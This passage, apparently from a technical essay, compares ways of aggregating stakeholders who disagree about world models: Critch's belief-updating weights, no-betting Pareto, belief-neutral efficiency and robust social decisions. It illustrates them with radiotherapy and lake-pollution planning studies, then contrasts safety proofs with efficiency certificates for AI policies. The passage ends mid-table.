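The factor $\mathbb P_j(o \mid a)$ is the probability that party $j$'s model assigned to the system's observation. Influence shifts towards the party whose model predicted the observation better. Suppose both weights start at 0.5, and party 1's model assigned the observation a probability of 0.9 while party 2's assigned it 0.3. Multiplying each weight by the corresponding probability gives 0.45 and 0.15, which rescale to weights of 0.75 and 0.25. A second observation with the same probabilities would move the weights to 0.9 and 0.1.

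If the system has to choose from the middle column of the table, R has the highest weighted sum at the start (6.5, against 5 for P) and after one such observation (7.25, against 7). After two, P is ahead by 8.2 to 7.7. An ordinary planner that began with equal probabilities for the two models would also come to assign model 1 a higher probability, but it would use the new probabilities to predict both stakeholders' returns and would not change how it weighs their interests. Critch's system gives stakeholder 1's interests more weight because stakeholder 1 was right about the facts.

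With fixed weights, the parties would miss out on gains, as Critch shows with the example of a robot dividing a cake. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90% sure that the tint will be green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake on seeing red and Bob the whole cake on seeing green, each expects 27, compared with 20 from splitting the cake. No robot with fixed weights can match this bet for both of them, because the tint has no bearing on how much either of them likes cake. If the parties have the same beliefs, the weights never change and the rule reduces to a fixed weighted sum.

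### Would the losing side stand by it?

The parties judge the policy before the system acts, and they may judge it differently later. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tested this in a small grid world that simulates a frozen lake. One principal (a party the system serves) wanted the system to reach goal 1 and was certain that every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move failed with probability 0.2.

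When moves always succeeded, the system first headed for goal 2. Each success multiplied the second principal's weight, relative to the first's, by 0.8. After eight successes in a row, this relative weight had fallen to about 0.17 of its starting value, and the system turned towards goal 1. In the slippery version, the first move failed. The first principal had called failure impossible, so that principal's weight fell to zero at once and the system went to goal 2.

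Desai and colleagues then simulated how the losing principal would rate the system's prospects at each step. The second principal's expectations stayed high until the system turned, then dropped sharply. The first principal could see after a single slip that the system would never reach goal 1. Desai and colleagues warn that losing parties "may be tempted to end cooperation".

Once the camera shows red, Bob cannot object that the outcome is inefficient, because any other division of the cake is worse for Alice. He can object that misjudging a camera is no reason for his interests to count less. That objection seems stronger for the principal on the ice, who made one overconfident forecast and lost all influence for good. Critch's side can answer that both parties preferred these terms to an even split, and that any fixed weights would have left at least one of them expecting less. Whether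 that answer is enough probably depends on the stakes, since people accept losing a cake this way more readily than losing their say over a system that governs them.

Critch acknowledges other gaps. The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have already chosen not to change their own in response, which is unrealistic if one party has seen evidence that the other hasn't. The parties may also gain by misreporting their beliefs. And a policy that serves only one party is also Pareto optimal, with weights of 1 and 0, so the parties still need to bargain over the initial weights.

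### Agreement for incompatible reasons

A more basic objection is that the agreement between Alice and Bob shouldn't count for much. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called such cases *spurious unanimity*. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), he objects that the Pareto principle doesn't distinguish people who agree on a choice and the reasons for it from people who agree on the choice for conflicting reasons. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, illustrates the idea with two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

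The best-known example is a duel in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2001; journal version 2004). Two gentlemen agree to fight at dawn, and one of them will die. Either could back down, but both prefer to fight because each expects to win. They can't both be right about their chances. A society that respected their unanimous preference would be endorsing a fight that neither would want if they agreed on the odds.

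The paper's remedy is to respect unanimity only when the choice depends on events to which everyone gives the same probability. Society's utilities and probabilities must then both be weighted averages of the individuals'. But people can agree on a probability by coincidence. Suppose there are three states of the world. Alice has evidence that rules out state 3, and she gives state 2 a probability of 0.1. Bob has evidence that rules out state 1, and he also gives state 2 a probability of 0.1. Both would bet against state 2, so under the restricted principle society should too, even though their combined evidence proves that state 2 is true. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes this kind of objection and adds that a planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the principle would already know enough to pool their information.

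### No-betting Pareto dominance

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, keep the ordinary Pareto test and add a second condition. A policy *no-betting dominates* another if

1. everyone whom the switch affects prefers it, by their own beliefs, and
2. some single probability distribution exists under which they would all still prefer it.

Nobody has to hold that shared belief. The condition separates bets from useful trades between people who disagree. In one of the paper's examples, Ann and Bill bet on the price of oil, and no shared belief could make both want the bet. In another, Agnes thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success. Barry, an investor, puts the chance at 30% but still finds it worthwhile to risk $1 million for half the profit. Both would still want the deal if Barry shared Agnes's optimism, so it meets the condition.

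The cake bet fails because Alice would need the probability of red to be above two thirds, and Bob would need it to be below one third.

More surprisingly, so does the switch from T to R in the middle column of the table. Let $q$ be a shared probability of model 1. Stakeholder 1 prefers R only if $q$ is above 3/7, and stakeholder 2 prefers R only if $q$ is below 1/3. T is therefore undominated in the no-betting sense, as are the other three policies. The switch has the structure of a bet in which each stakeholder backs their own model, even though R looks like the steadier choice. Stakeholder 1 gains 4 if model 1 is true and loses 3 otherwise, while stakeholder 2 loses 2 if model 1 is true and gains 1 otherwise.

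A theorem in the paper gives a short proof of this. A suitable shared belief exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the people, the new policy has a higher weighted sum in at least one model. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, T scores 7.5 against R's 7.3 in model 1, and 5.5 against 5.3 in model 2. So no shared belief favours R for both people, and a checker can confirm this result without knowing what anyone believes.

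The criterion can also approve a worse switch. With the beliefs swapped, both stakeholders prefer T to R, and at $q = 0.4$ they would both still prefer it, by 0.2 each, so T no-betting dominates R. The criterion thus approves moving from a policy that meets the safety limit of 5 in both models to one that breaks it in both, based on a probability that neither stakeholder would accept.

Allowing any shared belief also makes the test sensitive to the list of models. Gilboa and colleagues point out that a bet can pass if we add a state in which the new policy brings everyone eternal bliss, even if all the parties are certain that the state won't occur. In the original case, R would no-betting dominate T if someone added a third model in which R returned 100 to each stakeholder and T returned nothing. Gilboa and colleagues defend allowing any shared belief on the grounds that once beliefs conflict,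 somebody is wrong, and then everybody might be. That is reasonable, but it gives whoever writes the list of models a good deal of power over the result. Gilboa and Samuelson later argued in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the definition may also be too narrow for people who don't reason with precise probabilities.

### Belief-neutral efficiency

The no-betting test can only remove rankings. Under it, the cake bet is not an improvement on splitting the cake, but splitting doesn't rank above the bet either, because Alice and Bob both prefer the bet. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) proposes a criterion by which such a bet is bad. It evaluates everyone's returns under one shared belief at a time, rather than each person's returns under their own belief. The *reasonable* beliefs are all the weighted averages of the individuals'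 beliefs. An outcome is *belief-neutral efficient* if it is efficient under every reasonable belief, and *belief-neutral inefficient* if it is inefficient under every one.

Their main example is a bet between two economists about the filling of a pillow. Each was 90% sure of being right. The loser would pay the winner $100, but they had to cut the pillow open to find out who had won, and the winner would then spend $50 replacing it. Each expected to make $35. Under any shared belief, the payment only moves money between them, and together they lose $50 for certain. For instance, if the first economist's belief is correct, both would do better on average if the second paid the first $80 and they left the pillow alone.

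The cake bet is also belief-neutral inefficient. If Alice is right about the camera, the bet is worth 27 to her and 3 to Bob. A robot that ignored the tint, split the cake a fifth of the time and otherwise gave it all to Alice would provide 28 to her and 4 to Bob. A similar lottery beats the bet under every other reasonable belief. So a policy can be Pareto optimal by Critch's theorem and still be inefficient by this criterion, whatever the camera is like. Which verdict should guide an AI system depends on whether people's expectations under their own beliefs deserve respect when those beliefs can't all be true, and the mathematics doesn't settle that.

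For the table, belief-neutral efficiency means efficiency in every model in the uncertainty set, which contains models 1 and 2 and every average of them. T passes, because no policy dominates it at any value of $q$. R is efficient at some values and not at others, so it gets no verdict, and neither do P and S. The results are the same if the stakeholders swap beliefs, since the set of averages doesn't change. In the original case, the criterion therefore certifies T even though both stakeholders expect R to serve them better and T breaks the safety limit in both models.

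Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that their criterion is paternalistic, and they intend it for cases where the planner has evidence that people's beliefs are distorted. They also accept that it is incomplete. For example, if one economist had thought the pillow contained poison, so that opening it might benefit the public, the bet would have been efficient under some reasonable beliefs and inefficient under others. In such cases, there may be no option that is either belief-neutral efficient or belief-neutral inefficient, and they advise leaving people alone. Gilboa and colleagues worry that the alternative that beats an outcome may change from one belief to the next, so the criterion can reject an outcome without identifying any single alternative that people would prefer.

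### When beliefs are imprecise

Confidence in one exact model is an extreme case, and people with some doubt may find that their views overlap. *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) lets each person regard a range of probabilities as plausible. Someone *unambiguously* prefers one policy to another if it gives them a higher expected utility for every probability in their range. The paper proposes that if everyone unambiguously prefers one policy to another, society should too.

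If people's interests differ enough, this principle holds exactly when society maximises a weighted sum of utilities and uses only probabilities that everyone with positive weight finds plausible. Suppose the French government puts the chance of 4°C of warming under some policy at 10% to 50%, and the British government puts it at 40% to 60%. The European Commission should then use only probabilities from 40% to 50%, the range both governments find plausible.

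If the ranges don't overlap, the principle can hold only if society gives somebody's interests no weight. This happens in the table when each stakeholder is certain of a different model. One of them must then be a dictator, so society chooses P if the dictator is stakeholder 1 and S if it is stakeholder 2, and cannot choose R or T.

A little doubt changes this. Suppose stakeholder 1 puts the probability of model 1 between 0.6 and 1, and stakeholder 2 puts it between 0 and 0.7. Society must then use probabilities from 0.6 to 0.7. Throughout that range, both stakeholders do better with R than with P or S, but stakeholder 1 does better with R than with T, and stakeholder 2 does better with T than with R. This leaves an ordinary conflict of interest between R and T. Society chooses R if it weights the stakeholders equally, and T if it gives stakeholder 2 twice as much weight as stakeholder 1.

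For stakeholders whose beliefs have nothing in common, Danan and colleagues offer a weaker principle, which applies only when everyone has the same preferences over the possible outcomes. Society may then use any weighted average of probabilities that stakeholders find plausible. P, R and S meet the shared-preference condition because, in both models, each gives stakeholder 2 exactly 1 less than stakeholder 1. The stakeholders therefore disagree only about the facts when comparing these three policies. T creates a conflict of interest, so the weaker principle doesn't apply to comparisons with it.

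The axioms give little guidance when each stakeholder is certain of a different model, because they allow every value of $q$ from 0 to 1. A society that keeps the whole range and counts both people equally still has to decide how cautious to be. The most cautious rule compares options by their lowest expected total and picks T, which yields 13 in either model. The least cautious rule compares them by their highest and picks P, which yields 17 in model 1. A rule that uses a weighted average of the two totals picks R if the lowest gets between 20% and 50% of the weight. As before, caution about the total does not protect the individual who gets 4.

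All these repairs assume that the truth lies somewhere among the stakeholders' beliefs or, for the no-betting test, among the listed states. Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, considers a planner who fears that everyone's model may be somewhat wrong, and opens with the example of experts who disagree about whether AI will advance medicine or cause mass unemployment and even human extinction. Under the weaker principle of Danan and colleagues, such a planner always adopts one person's belief rather than blending the experts' beliefs. One reason is that the planner regards a blend as an artifact with less evidence behind it than either of the beliefs it combines.

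Blending becomes possible again if people's interests differ, their ranges overlap and those ranges have a suitable shape. Mudekereza's planner then gives more weight to people with narrower ranges because they are more confident, whereas Critch's rule adjusts weights according to whose predictions come true. A narrow range can reflect better evidence, but even the narrowest possible range can come from misplaced certainty, like that of the principal who was sure the ice wasn't slippery.

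## Case studies in which plans were re-tested in other models

The theorems show that a plan can be efficient in one model and dominated in another, but not how often this happens to plans that people would use in practice. The best evidence comes from radiotherapy and water planning, which both have long experience of unreliable models. Radiotherapists re-test treatment plans for the case where the patient lies slightly out of position, and water planners re-test theirs under other assumptions about natural conditions and demand.

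### Worse than predicted, or worse than a rival

Re-testing a plan in a new model can reveal two separate problems. The plan may be *degraded*, meaning it returns less in the new model than in the model used to choose it. Another available plan may also dominate it in the new model.

Degradation and loss of Pareto efficiency can each occur without the other. When a cancelled project halved every return in the four-policy table, P was degraded but still efficient. In the example with policy Z, P returned the (9, 8) that the model predicted, but Z dominated it.

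A plan that performs worse in a new model than in the one used to certify it may fall below a safety limit. It may still be Pareto optimal, however, because there may be no other plan that dominates it in the new model. Analysts can detect the drop in performance by running only the original plan in the new model, but to test for domination they also have to run alternative plans there, and the result depends on which alternatives they include.

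### Proton therapy

A proton beam deposits most of its dose near the end of its path and almost none beyond, so doctors can irradiate a tumour next to a vital organ. But if the patient is a few millimetres out of position, or the protons travel further than predicted from the scan, the peak dose falls in the wrong place.

In *Including Robustness in Multi-criteria Optimization for Intensity Modulated Proton Therapy* (2011), Chen, Unkelbach and colleagues planned treatment for a patient with a chordoma, a bone tumour, close to the brainstem. Their two objectives were to minimise the average shortfall of the tumour dose below the prescribed 78 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed dose) and to minimise the highest dose anywhere in the brainstem or spinal cord.

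One proton therapy study computed five plans along the efficient frontier for a perfectly positioned patient, then recalculated the doses in 29 scenarios. These were the nominal scenario, 26 in which the patient was shifted by 3 mm in different directions, one in which all the protons went too far and one in which they all stopped short. One of the five plans met the clinical goals in the nominal scenario but was inadequate in several of the others.

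Chen and colleagues also looked for better plans by computing a second frontier from each objective's worst value over the 29 scenarios, a criterion called point-based minmax efficiency. Judged by these worst values, the nominal plans could be improved. This result concerns domination only among vectors of worst values, so it doesn't show that a robust plan was better for both objectives in any particular scenario. They don't count how many of the five nominal plans a robust plan beat on both worst values.

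Robustness worsened the trade-off between protecting the brainstem and covering the tumour, so planners had to accept worse coverage for the same protection. Robustness also made plans worse in the nominal scenario, where nothing goes wrong. One robust plan limited the brainstem dose to about 67 Gy in the worst scenario but still delivered 62 Gy in the nominal one.

Chen and colleagues searched again, keeping the worst-scenario limit of 67 Gy and holding the nominal shortfall in tumour dose at 0.2 Gy. They found that the nominal brainstem dose could fall from 62 to 53 Gy with no noticeable loss of worst-case tumour coverage. The first robust plan had almost the same flaw as R2, which matches R in the worst case but returns less otherwise.

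The paper states that all its robust plans remain Pareto optimal when the nominal values count as two further objectives. That follows only if no other plan ties with them on the worst values, and the 9 Gy saving shows that at least one came very close. (The improved plan may still be worse in some of the other scenarios, because the search considered only nominal and worst values. So it isn't a proven case of domination across models.)

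The usual safeguard in radiotherapy is to irradiate a margin around the tumour. This works for X-rays because their dose pattern hardly changes when the patient moves, but the dose pattern of protons does change. For a second patient, with a tumour at the base of the skull, Chen and colleagues compared a plan that used a 3 mm margin with a robust plan optimised for nine scenarios. Both plans met every constraint in the nominal scenario. The margin plan gave parts of the tumour far too little or too much dose in some of the other scenarios, and only the robust plan kept the brainstem at or below 60 Gy in every scenario. Chen and colleagues compared only two plans under a list of constraints, without a frontier, so the comparison provides little evidence about efficiency.

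These tests favoured the robust plans, because the same scenarios were used to optimise and evaluate them. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in one comparison for the chordoma, in which they optimised plans for only nine scenarios, with shifts along the three axes, and re-evaluated them in all 29. The worst-case values got worse, so the frontier computed from nine scenarios had been too optimistic. The 20 extra shifts were diagonal and at most 3 mm long. However, the plans made for nine scenarios had better nominal quality than those made for 29.

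Judging each objective by its own worst scenario can also miss opportunities, as Bokrantz and Fredriksson show with a radiotherapy plan for a prostate cancer patient. The two objectives penalise errors in the tumour dose and dose to healthy tissue, chiefly the rectum. The 27 scenarios are the nominal one and shifts of 1 cm along one, two or three axes, with no errors in how far the protons travel. Bokrantz and Fredriksson optimised every plan for all 27 scenarios, so the example doesn't show how many nominal plans would survive a re-test.

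The example instead compares two robust plans found with different scores. One score adds the two penalties. The other raises each penalty to the tenth power before adding them, so the larger one almost determines the result, which brings the method close to the point-based version. Both plans covered the tumour in the nominal scenario and underdosed it when the patient shifted in one diagonal direction. When the patient shifted in the opposite direction, only the plan from the first score covered the tumour.

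Better coverage in scenarios other than the worst barely improves the tenth-power score, so the optimizer did not add it, even where it would not have harmed the rectum. The additive plan had extra dose at the front of the tumour, where no shift could move it into the rectum.

The additive plan does not dominate the tenth-power plan. The tenth-power plan had slightly better worst values for both objectives, so it did better on each objective in the scenario where the additive plan did worst on that objective. Both plans are also hull-based efficient. The tenth-power plan's small gain in the worst case came with lower tumour coverage, and most patients would probably not think the gain worth it.

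### From a city's water supply to many-objective search

Water planners often work under *deep uncertainty*, where people can't agree on the probabilities or even on how to describe the system. *Many-Objective Robust Decision Making for Water Supply Portfolio Planning Under Deep Uncertainty* (2012) presented a procedure for such cases and applied it to the water supply of a city in the Lower Rio Grande Valley in Texas. An evolutionary algorithm searches for plans with efficient trade-offs by repeatedly varying plans and selecting among them. Planners then test every plan in many other plausible states of the world and use data mining to find the assumptions that control its cost and reliability. Kasprzyk and colleagues described the method in full in 2013.

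In that version, the search uses a single reference scenario, and the plans it keeps are re-tested afterwards. The re-test can expose a weak plan but can't recover one that the search didn't keep. Eker and Kwakkel (2018), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, warn that the method may miss strategies that are only nearly optimal in the reference scenario but more robust overall. R is such a strategy, since a search in model 1 would discard it in favour of P.

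Watson and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Incorporating deeply uncertain factors into the many objective search process*, extended the search to several scenarios. They chose the extra scenarios from the conditions in which earlier plans had failed, and showed that a plan's performance depends on the scenario for which it was found. Searching in several scenarios produces a more varied list of plans, but searching in both model 1 and model 2 still wouldn't find R, because R is efficient in neither.

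Eker and Kwakkel also object to how the extra scenarios were chosen, because picking a few points from a range of failures is subjective and different plans fail under different conditions. They propose keeping only the scenarios in which every outcome is in the worse half of its range, then choosing the few whose outcomes differ most from one another. For a hypothetical lake, this method gave more varied trade-offs and more robust plans than a search in the reference scenario alone.

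In most of these studies the objectives are aspects of one decision-maker's problem. *Reducing regional drought vulnerabilities and multi city robustness conflicts* (Trindade, Reed and colleagues, 2017) comes closer to a bargain between stakeholders, because it involves several water utilities that share a region. Trindade and colleagues found that making one utility's supply as robust as possible could make the others' much less robust. They also found that searching for plans under a broad sample of uncertain conditions fundamentally changed the apparent trade-offs and substantially improved robustness, both for individual utilities and for the region. This suggests that there were better plans than the earlier ones. But proving that a given earlier plan was dominated would require finding a single plan that was at least as robust for every utility and more robust for at least one.

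### Counting dominated plans on a shallow lake

Much clearer evidence on domination comes from Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*. They used the same hypothetical lake as Eker and Kwakkel. A town decides how much pollution to release each year, and the lake changes as follows:

$$X_{t+1} = X_t + a_t + Y_t + \frac{X_t^q}{1+X_t^q} - bX_t.$$

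Here $X_t$ is the pollution in the lake, $a_t$ is the town's release and $Y_t$ is a random natural inflow. The fraction is the pollution that returns from the sediment, and $bX_t$ is the pollution that flows out. Past a critical level, the sediment returns pollution faster than the lake loses it, and the lake turns murky and stays that way unless someone cleans it up.

There are four objectives. Environmental regulators want low peak pollution, while farms and industry want the economic benefit of polluting. The other two objectives are to stay below the critical level as reliably as possible and to avoid abrupt changes in the town's releases. The alternative models use the same equation with different values for $b$, $q$, the mean and spread of the natural inflow, and the discount rate for future benefits.

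Bartholomew and Kwakkel compared three kinds of policy. One fixes the whole schedule of releases in advance. The other two set releases according to the state of the lake, either every ten years or every year. For each kind, they searched for efficient plans in a reference lake, repeated the search in four other lakes where those plans had failed, and separately searched for the most robust plans over a sample of 50 lakes.

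Bartholomew and Kwakkel measured robustness by *pass rates*. For each objective, the pass rate is the share of lakes in which the plan meets a threshold, such as an economic benefit of at least 0.75. The final test used 10,000 lakes. They then pooled the plans from all three searches and counted the plans that no other plan in the pool dominated. They did this for the pass rates and for the outcomes in each of five individual lakes. The table leaves out the plans from the repeated search, but those plans were in the pool.

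| Kind of policy | Plans optimised for | Number of plans | Undominated in the reference lake | Undominated in each of four harsher lakes | Undominated on pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | Reference lake | 90 | 85 | 9, 4, 41, 13 | 1 |
| Fixed schedule | Robustness over 50 lakes | 7 | 2 | 6, 2, 2, 3 | 7 |
| Ten-year rule | Reference lake | 48 | 46 | 34, 31, 34, 35 | 2 |
| Ten-year rule | Robustness over 50 lakes | 6 | 3 | 2, 1, 6, 4 | 6 |
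| Yearly rule | Reference lake | 110 | 109 | 73, 83, 30, 75 | 6 |
| Yearly rule | Robustness over 50 lakes | 22 | 4 | 16, 2, 2, 12 | 22 |

Only 9 of the 248 plans optimised for the reference lake were undominated on pass rates. In the harsher lakes, the same plans were undominated much more often. Averaged over the four lakes, 70% of the ten-year rules, 59% of the yearly rules and 19% of the fixed schedules were undominated. This ranking of the three kinds of plan is only suggestive, because each kind was tested in its own set of harsher lakes.

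The gap between the two tests is expected, because a plan can be undominated in a single lake thanks to a tiny advantage on one of four objectives, like the traveller's outer route, but a pass rate counts an advantage only if it carries the plan over a threshold. Domination on pass rates is therefore weaker evidence against a plan than domination across models. Barring ties, none of the 240 plans that were undominated in the reference lake can be dominated across models by another plan in the pool, because the other plan would have to match or beat it in that lake too.

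The harsher lakes also show that a plan can perform badly in a new model without being dominated there. Bartholomew and Kwakkel chose these lakes because the reference plans performed badly in them. In two of the four lakes used for the ten-year rules, no plan could have succeeded. With the parameters given for those lakes, the equation implies that while the lake is still clear, outflow exceeds what the sediment returns by at most about 0.005 a year in one and 0.006 in the other. The mean natural inflow is 0.047 and 0.019, so pollution must eventually pass the critical level even if the town releases nothing. In these two lakes, 34 and 35 of the 48 plans were undominated even though they failed to protect the lake, as any other plan would have.

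The plans optimised for robustness have the opposite profile. All 35 were undominated on pass rates over the 10,000 lakes, although the search had used only 50. But only 9 were undominated in the reference lake. Like R, many of these plans are hard to beat overall, but someone who knew which lake it was could easily find a better one.

Eight of the 248 plans optimised for the reference lake were dominated by plans from the other searches even when re-evaluated in that same lake. Either the evolutionary search had missed the dominating plans, or the random inflows differed on re-evaluation. Such a search only approximates the efficient set and does not certify that every plan it returns is undominated.

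### What robustness cost on the lake

Bartholomew and Kwakkel measured the loss from robustness by *hypervolume*, the size of the region of possible outcomes that at least one plan in a set dominates. In the reference lake, the robust fixed schedules covered 81% less than the schedules optimised for that lake. The loss was 28% for the ten-year rules and 34% for the yearly ones. These figures probably overstate what a town would lose by adopting one robust plan, because they partly reflect the size of the sets, and seven plans can't cover a frontier as well as ninety. In some of the harsher lakes, the robust plans covered more.

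Searching in five lakes was a compromise that needed less computation. It lost only 5% to 13% of the hypervolume in the reference lake. When compared on pass rates, 25 of its fixed schedules, 26 of its ten-year rules and 58 of its yearly rules were undominated. The share of each set that was undominated is less certain, because the paper gives two different sizes for these sets (e.g. 291 and 200 for the fixed schedules). Searching directly for robustness took six to ten times as many runs of the lake model. Bartholomew and Kwakkel recommend the five-lake search in general, and the direct search only for fixed schedules where robustness clearly matters most.

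Among the ten-year rules, the robust plans, which were found using the sample of 50 lakes, had better pass rates for economic benefit than the plans from the five-lake search, but worse ones for pollution and reliability. Bartholomew and Kwakkel say this is probably because the sample made heavy pollution look safer than it was.

The yearly rules are the closest equivalent here to a policy that an AI system learns in a simulator, because an algorithm tunes each rule in a simulated lake and the rule then responds to the lake's current state. Responding to the state raised pass rates, but only 6 of the 110 rules tuned in the reference lake were undominated on pass rates. The lake has a single state variable and a known equation, so these numbers can't be applied to systems trained in rich environments. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew complain that multi-objective reinforcement learning has mostly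 assumed a static environment, which suggests that comparable counts for such systems will be scarce.

### Who chose the alternative models

All of these re-tests used models rather than real outcomes. Chen and colleagues varied the patient's position and the protons' range, but they left out organ movement, which can be large in the lung and liver, and assumed that a range error affects all the beams alike. All 10,000 lakes were simulated with the same equation, so the test could not show how the plans would perform in a real lake with a process that the equation omits.

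The same researchers chose both the models used to find the plans and the alternatives used to re-test them, and these choices affect the results. The reference lake clears pollution quickly. Over nine tenths of the tested range for $b$ lies below its reference value, and three quarters of the range for the mean natural inflow lies above its reference value. The reference value of $q$, however, makes the lake easier to tip. A reference lake nearer the middle of the ranges might have produced plans with better pass rates. The results also depend on the thresholds. Nobody had established one for peak pollution, so Bartholomew and Kwakkel chose the lake's critical level.

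A pass rate depends on the ranges chosen for the test lakes, so it is not a probability of success. The sampling method spreads the test lakes evenly over those ranges, and widening a range towards harsher conditions would lower the pass rates without any new evidence about the lake. Radiotherapy has a similar problem. Chen and colleagues conclude that planners need more experience to decide how many scenarios to use and how large the errors should be, and that the answers may differ from patient to patient.

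People can check for degradation by comparing a plan's actual results with the model's predictions. Domination is much harder to check because it requires knowing what results a rival plan would have produced for the same patient or the same lake. If a decision recurs under similar conditions, people can alternate between plans and compare the average results. When a society adopts a plan only once, nobody observes the rival's outcome, and any estimate of it has to come from another model.

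## Whether an optimality certificate can survive model error as a safety proof aims to

After a plan has run, it is easier to check whether it broke a limit than whether another plan dominated it. Similarly, when a verifier works in advance from a world model, it is easier to prove that a plan will stay within its limits than that no other plan dominates it.

### The two claims side by side

Let $L_i$ be the least that stakeholder $i$ must receive, and let $\mathcal U$ again be the uncertainty set. Policy $\pi$ is safe in every model if

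$$\forall m \in \mathcal U,\; \forall i: \quad v_i(\pi, m) \ge L_i,$$

and efficient in every model if

$$\forall m \in \mathcal U,\; \forall \pi' \in \Pi: \quad \pi' \text{ does not dominate } \pi \text{ in } m.$$

The safety proof and the optimality certificate both make a claim about every model in $\mathcal U$, so both hold in the world if $\mathcal U$ contains the true model, and both may fail if it doesn't. Efficiency across models is different, because a policy only has to beat each rival for one stakeholder in one model, and that model may not be the true one.

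| | Safety in every model | Efficiency in every model | Efficiency across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds in the world if the set contains the true model | yes | yes | not necessarily |
| Policies the proof must consider | one | all available ones | all available ones |
| A new policy can refute it | no | yes | yes |
| Adding a model makes it | harder | harder | easier, barring ties |
| Counting a forgotten stakeholder can refute it | yes | only if there are exact ties | only if there are exact ties |

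A safety proof needs only lower bounds on one policy's returns. If R gives the stakeholders at least 6 and 5, it meets the limit of 5, whatever P, S and T return. An efficiency proof also needs upper bounds on every rival's returns, so it can fail when a rival does better than the model predicted. Suppose model 1 is right about everything except R, which returns (10, 8) instead of (8, 7). R then dominates P, although P is as safe as before.

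The discovery of policy U, which returns (10, 9) in model 1, would have the same effect. An efficiency certificate can therefore expire because somebody has a good idea. (A missing action by somebody else, such as an attack that the modellers didn't foresee, is another matter. It changes what the certified policy leads to, so it can break a safety proof too.)

The last row of the table favours efficiency, for the reason given earlier. By contrast, a proof that two people receive at least 5 guarantees nothing about what a third person receives.

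Adding models to the set makes it harder to prove that a policy is safe in every model or efficient in every model, though efficiency tends to fail sooner. If we add a third model in which R returns (7, 7), T returns (6, 6), and P and S return (3, 3), R is still safe in all three models. But T was the only policy efficient in both of the original models, and R dominates it in the new one, so no policy is efficient in all three. Designers who can't meet a safety limit can discuss lowering it, but exact efficiency has no limit to lower.

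### What a cautious abstraction preserves

Nobody can model the world in full detail, so a verifier has to work with a simplified model. In the stricter proposals of Dalrymple and colleagues, this model is a *sound abstraction*. Each real state corresponds to one or more abstract states, and everything that can happen in the real state has a counterpart in the model, which may also allow many things that can't happen. A proof that nothing the model allows breaks the limit therefore also holds for the real world.

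Suppose an abstraction keeps only the range of each stakeholder's return over models 1 and 2. R's ranges are 6 to 8 and 5 to 7, which is enough to prove R safe. T's ranges are 4 to 9 for both stakeholders, and P's are 2 to 9 and 1 to 8. All these ranges are correct, but T loses its efficiency certificate because the ranges allow T to return (4, 4) while P returns (9, 8). The abstraction no longer records that the same model determines both policies' returns.

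A coarse model can also leave out policies that dominate the certified one. Suppose a car returns (5, 5) to two stakeholders if it drives slowly. If it drives fast, it returns (8, 8) on a dry road and (0, 0) on a wet one. We can use a model that does not distinguish wet roads from dry ones to prove that always driving slowly returns at least 5 to each stakeholder, and the proof holds in the real world. We can also prove that always driving slowly has the best worst case among the policies the model can describe. But driving fast when the road is dry and slowly when it is wet dominates always driving slowly, and no search within the coarse model would find this policy.

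### The argument over world models

Dalrymple and colleagues want world models that handle both Bayesian uncertainty, which comes with probabilities, and *Knightian* uncertainty, where nobody has good grounds to assign any. Their main example of Knightian uncertainty is human behaviour. An accurate and readable model of a person is probably out of reach, so they suggest listing possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check the specification against every one.

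Some proponents of safety proofs answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also give a simple way to discount a guarantee for model error. If a policy provably meets its specification in the model over $n$ steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, the policy meets it in the world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 100 steps, that is about 90%.

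A claim of efficiency can't set aside the other 10% of cases in the same way, because it depends on expected returns, and what happens in those cases can give a rival the higher expected return.

The Open Agency Architecture, davidad's proposal with the bargaining solver, would represent the world by *credal sets*, which are closed convex sets of probability distributions. A verified simulator would search these sets for ways a policy could go wrong and feed the pessimistic results back into training. AI heuristics could speed up the search but could not affect whether its answer is correct. According to a comment under the post, the set must be wide enough to include some model that exposes a harmful plan, but narrow enough for a useful policy to pass.

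Over a convex set of models, safety is easier to check than efficiency. If a policy returns at least 5 in two models, it returns at least 5 in every average of them, so checking the corners of the set is enough. But a policy that is efficient at every corner can still be inefficient in between, as the earlier example of (10, 0) and (0, 10) showed.

The mathematics that davidad had in mind is *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning and decision-making that evaluates each policy by the worst member of a set of hypotheses. In 2023 Kolly and Segerie knew of no simulation that anyone had run with it. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, present the first working agent. It stores a finite set of evaluators, each of which values a return function $f$ at

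$$\lambda\, \mathbb E_\mu[f] + b,$$

where $\mu$ is a probability distribution over histories, $\lambda$ is a weight and $b$ carries the value of possibilities that observations have since ruled out. The agent picks the policy whose lowest value is highest. It needs to keep only the corners of each set, since only they can determine the worst case.

In the most informative test, the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms that give a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and 0.3, without knowing which is which. In "risky" worlds, the 0.7 arm occasionally gives a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The Bayesian agents in the table start with a fixed estimate of that probability and always take the action that looks best. Regret is how far an agent falls short of the best policy for a known world.

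| Actual share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
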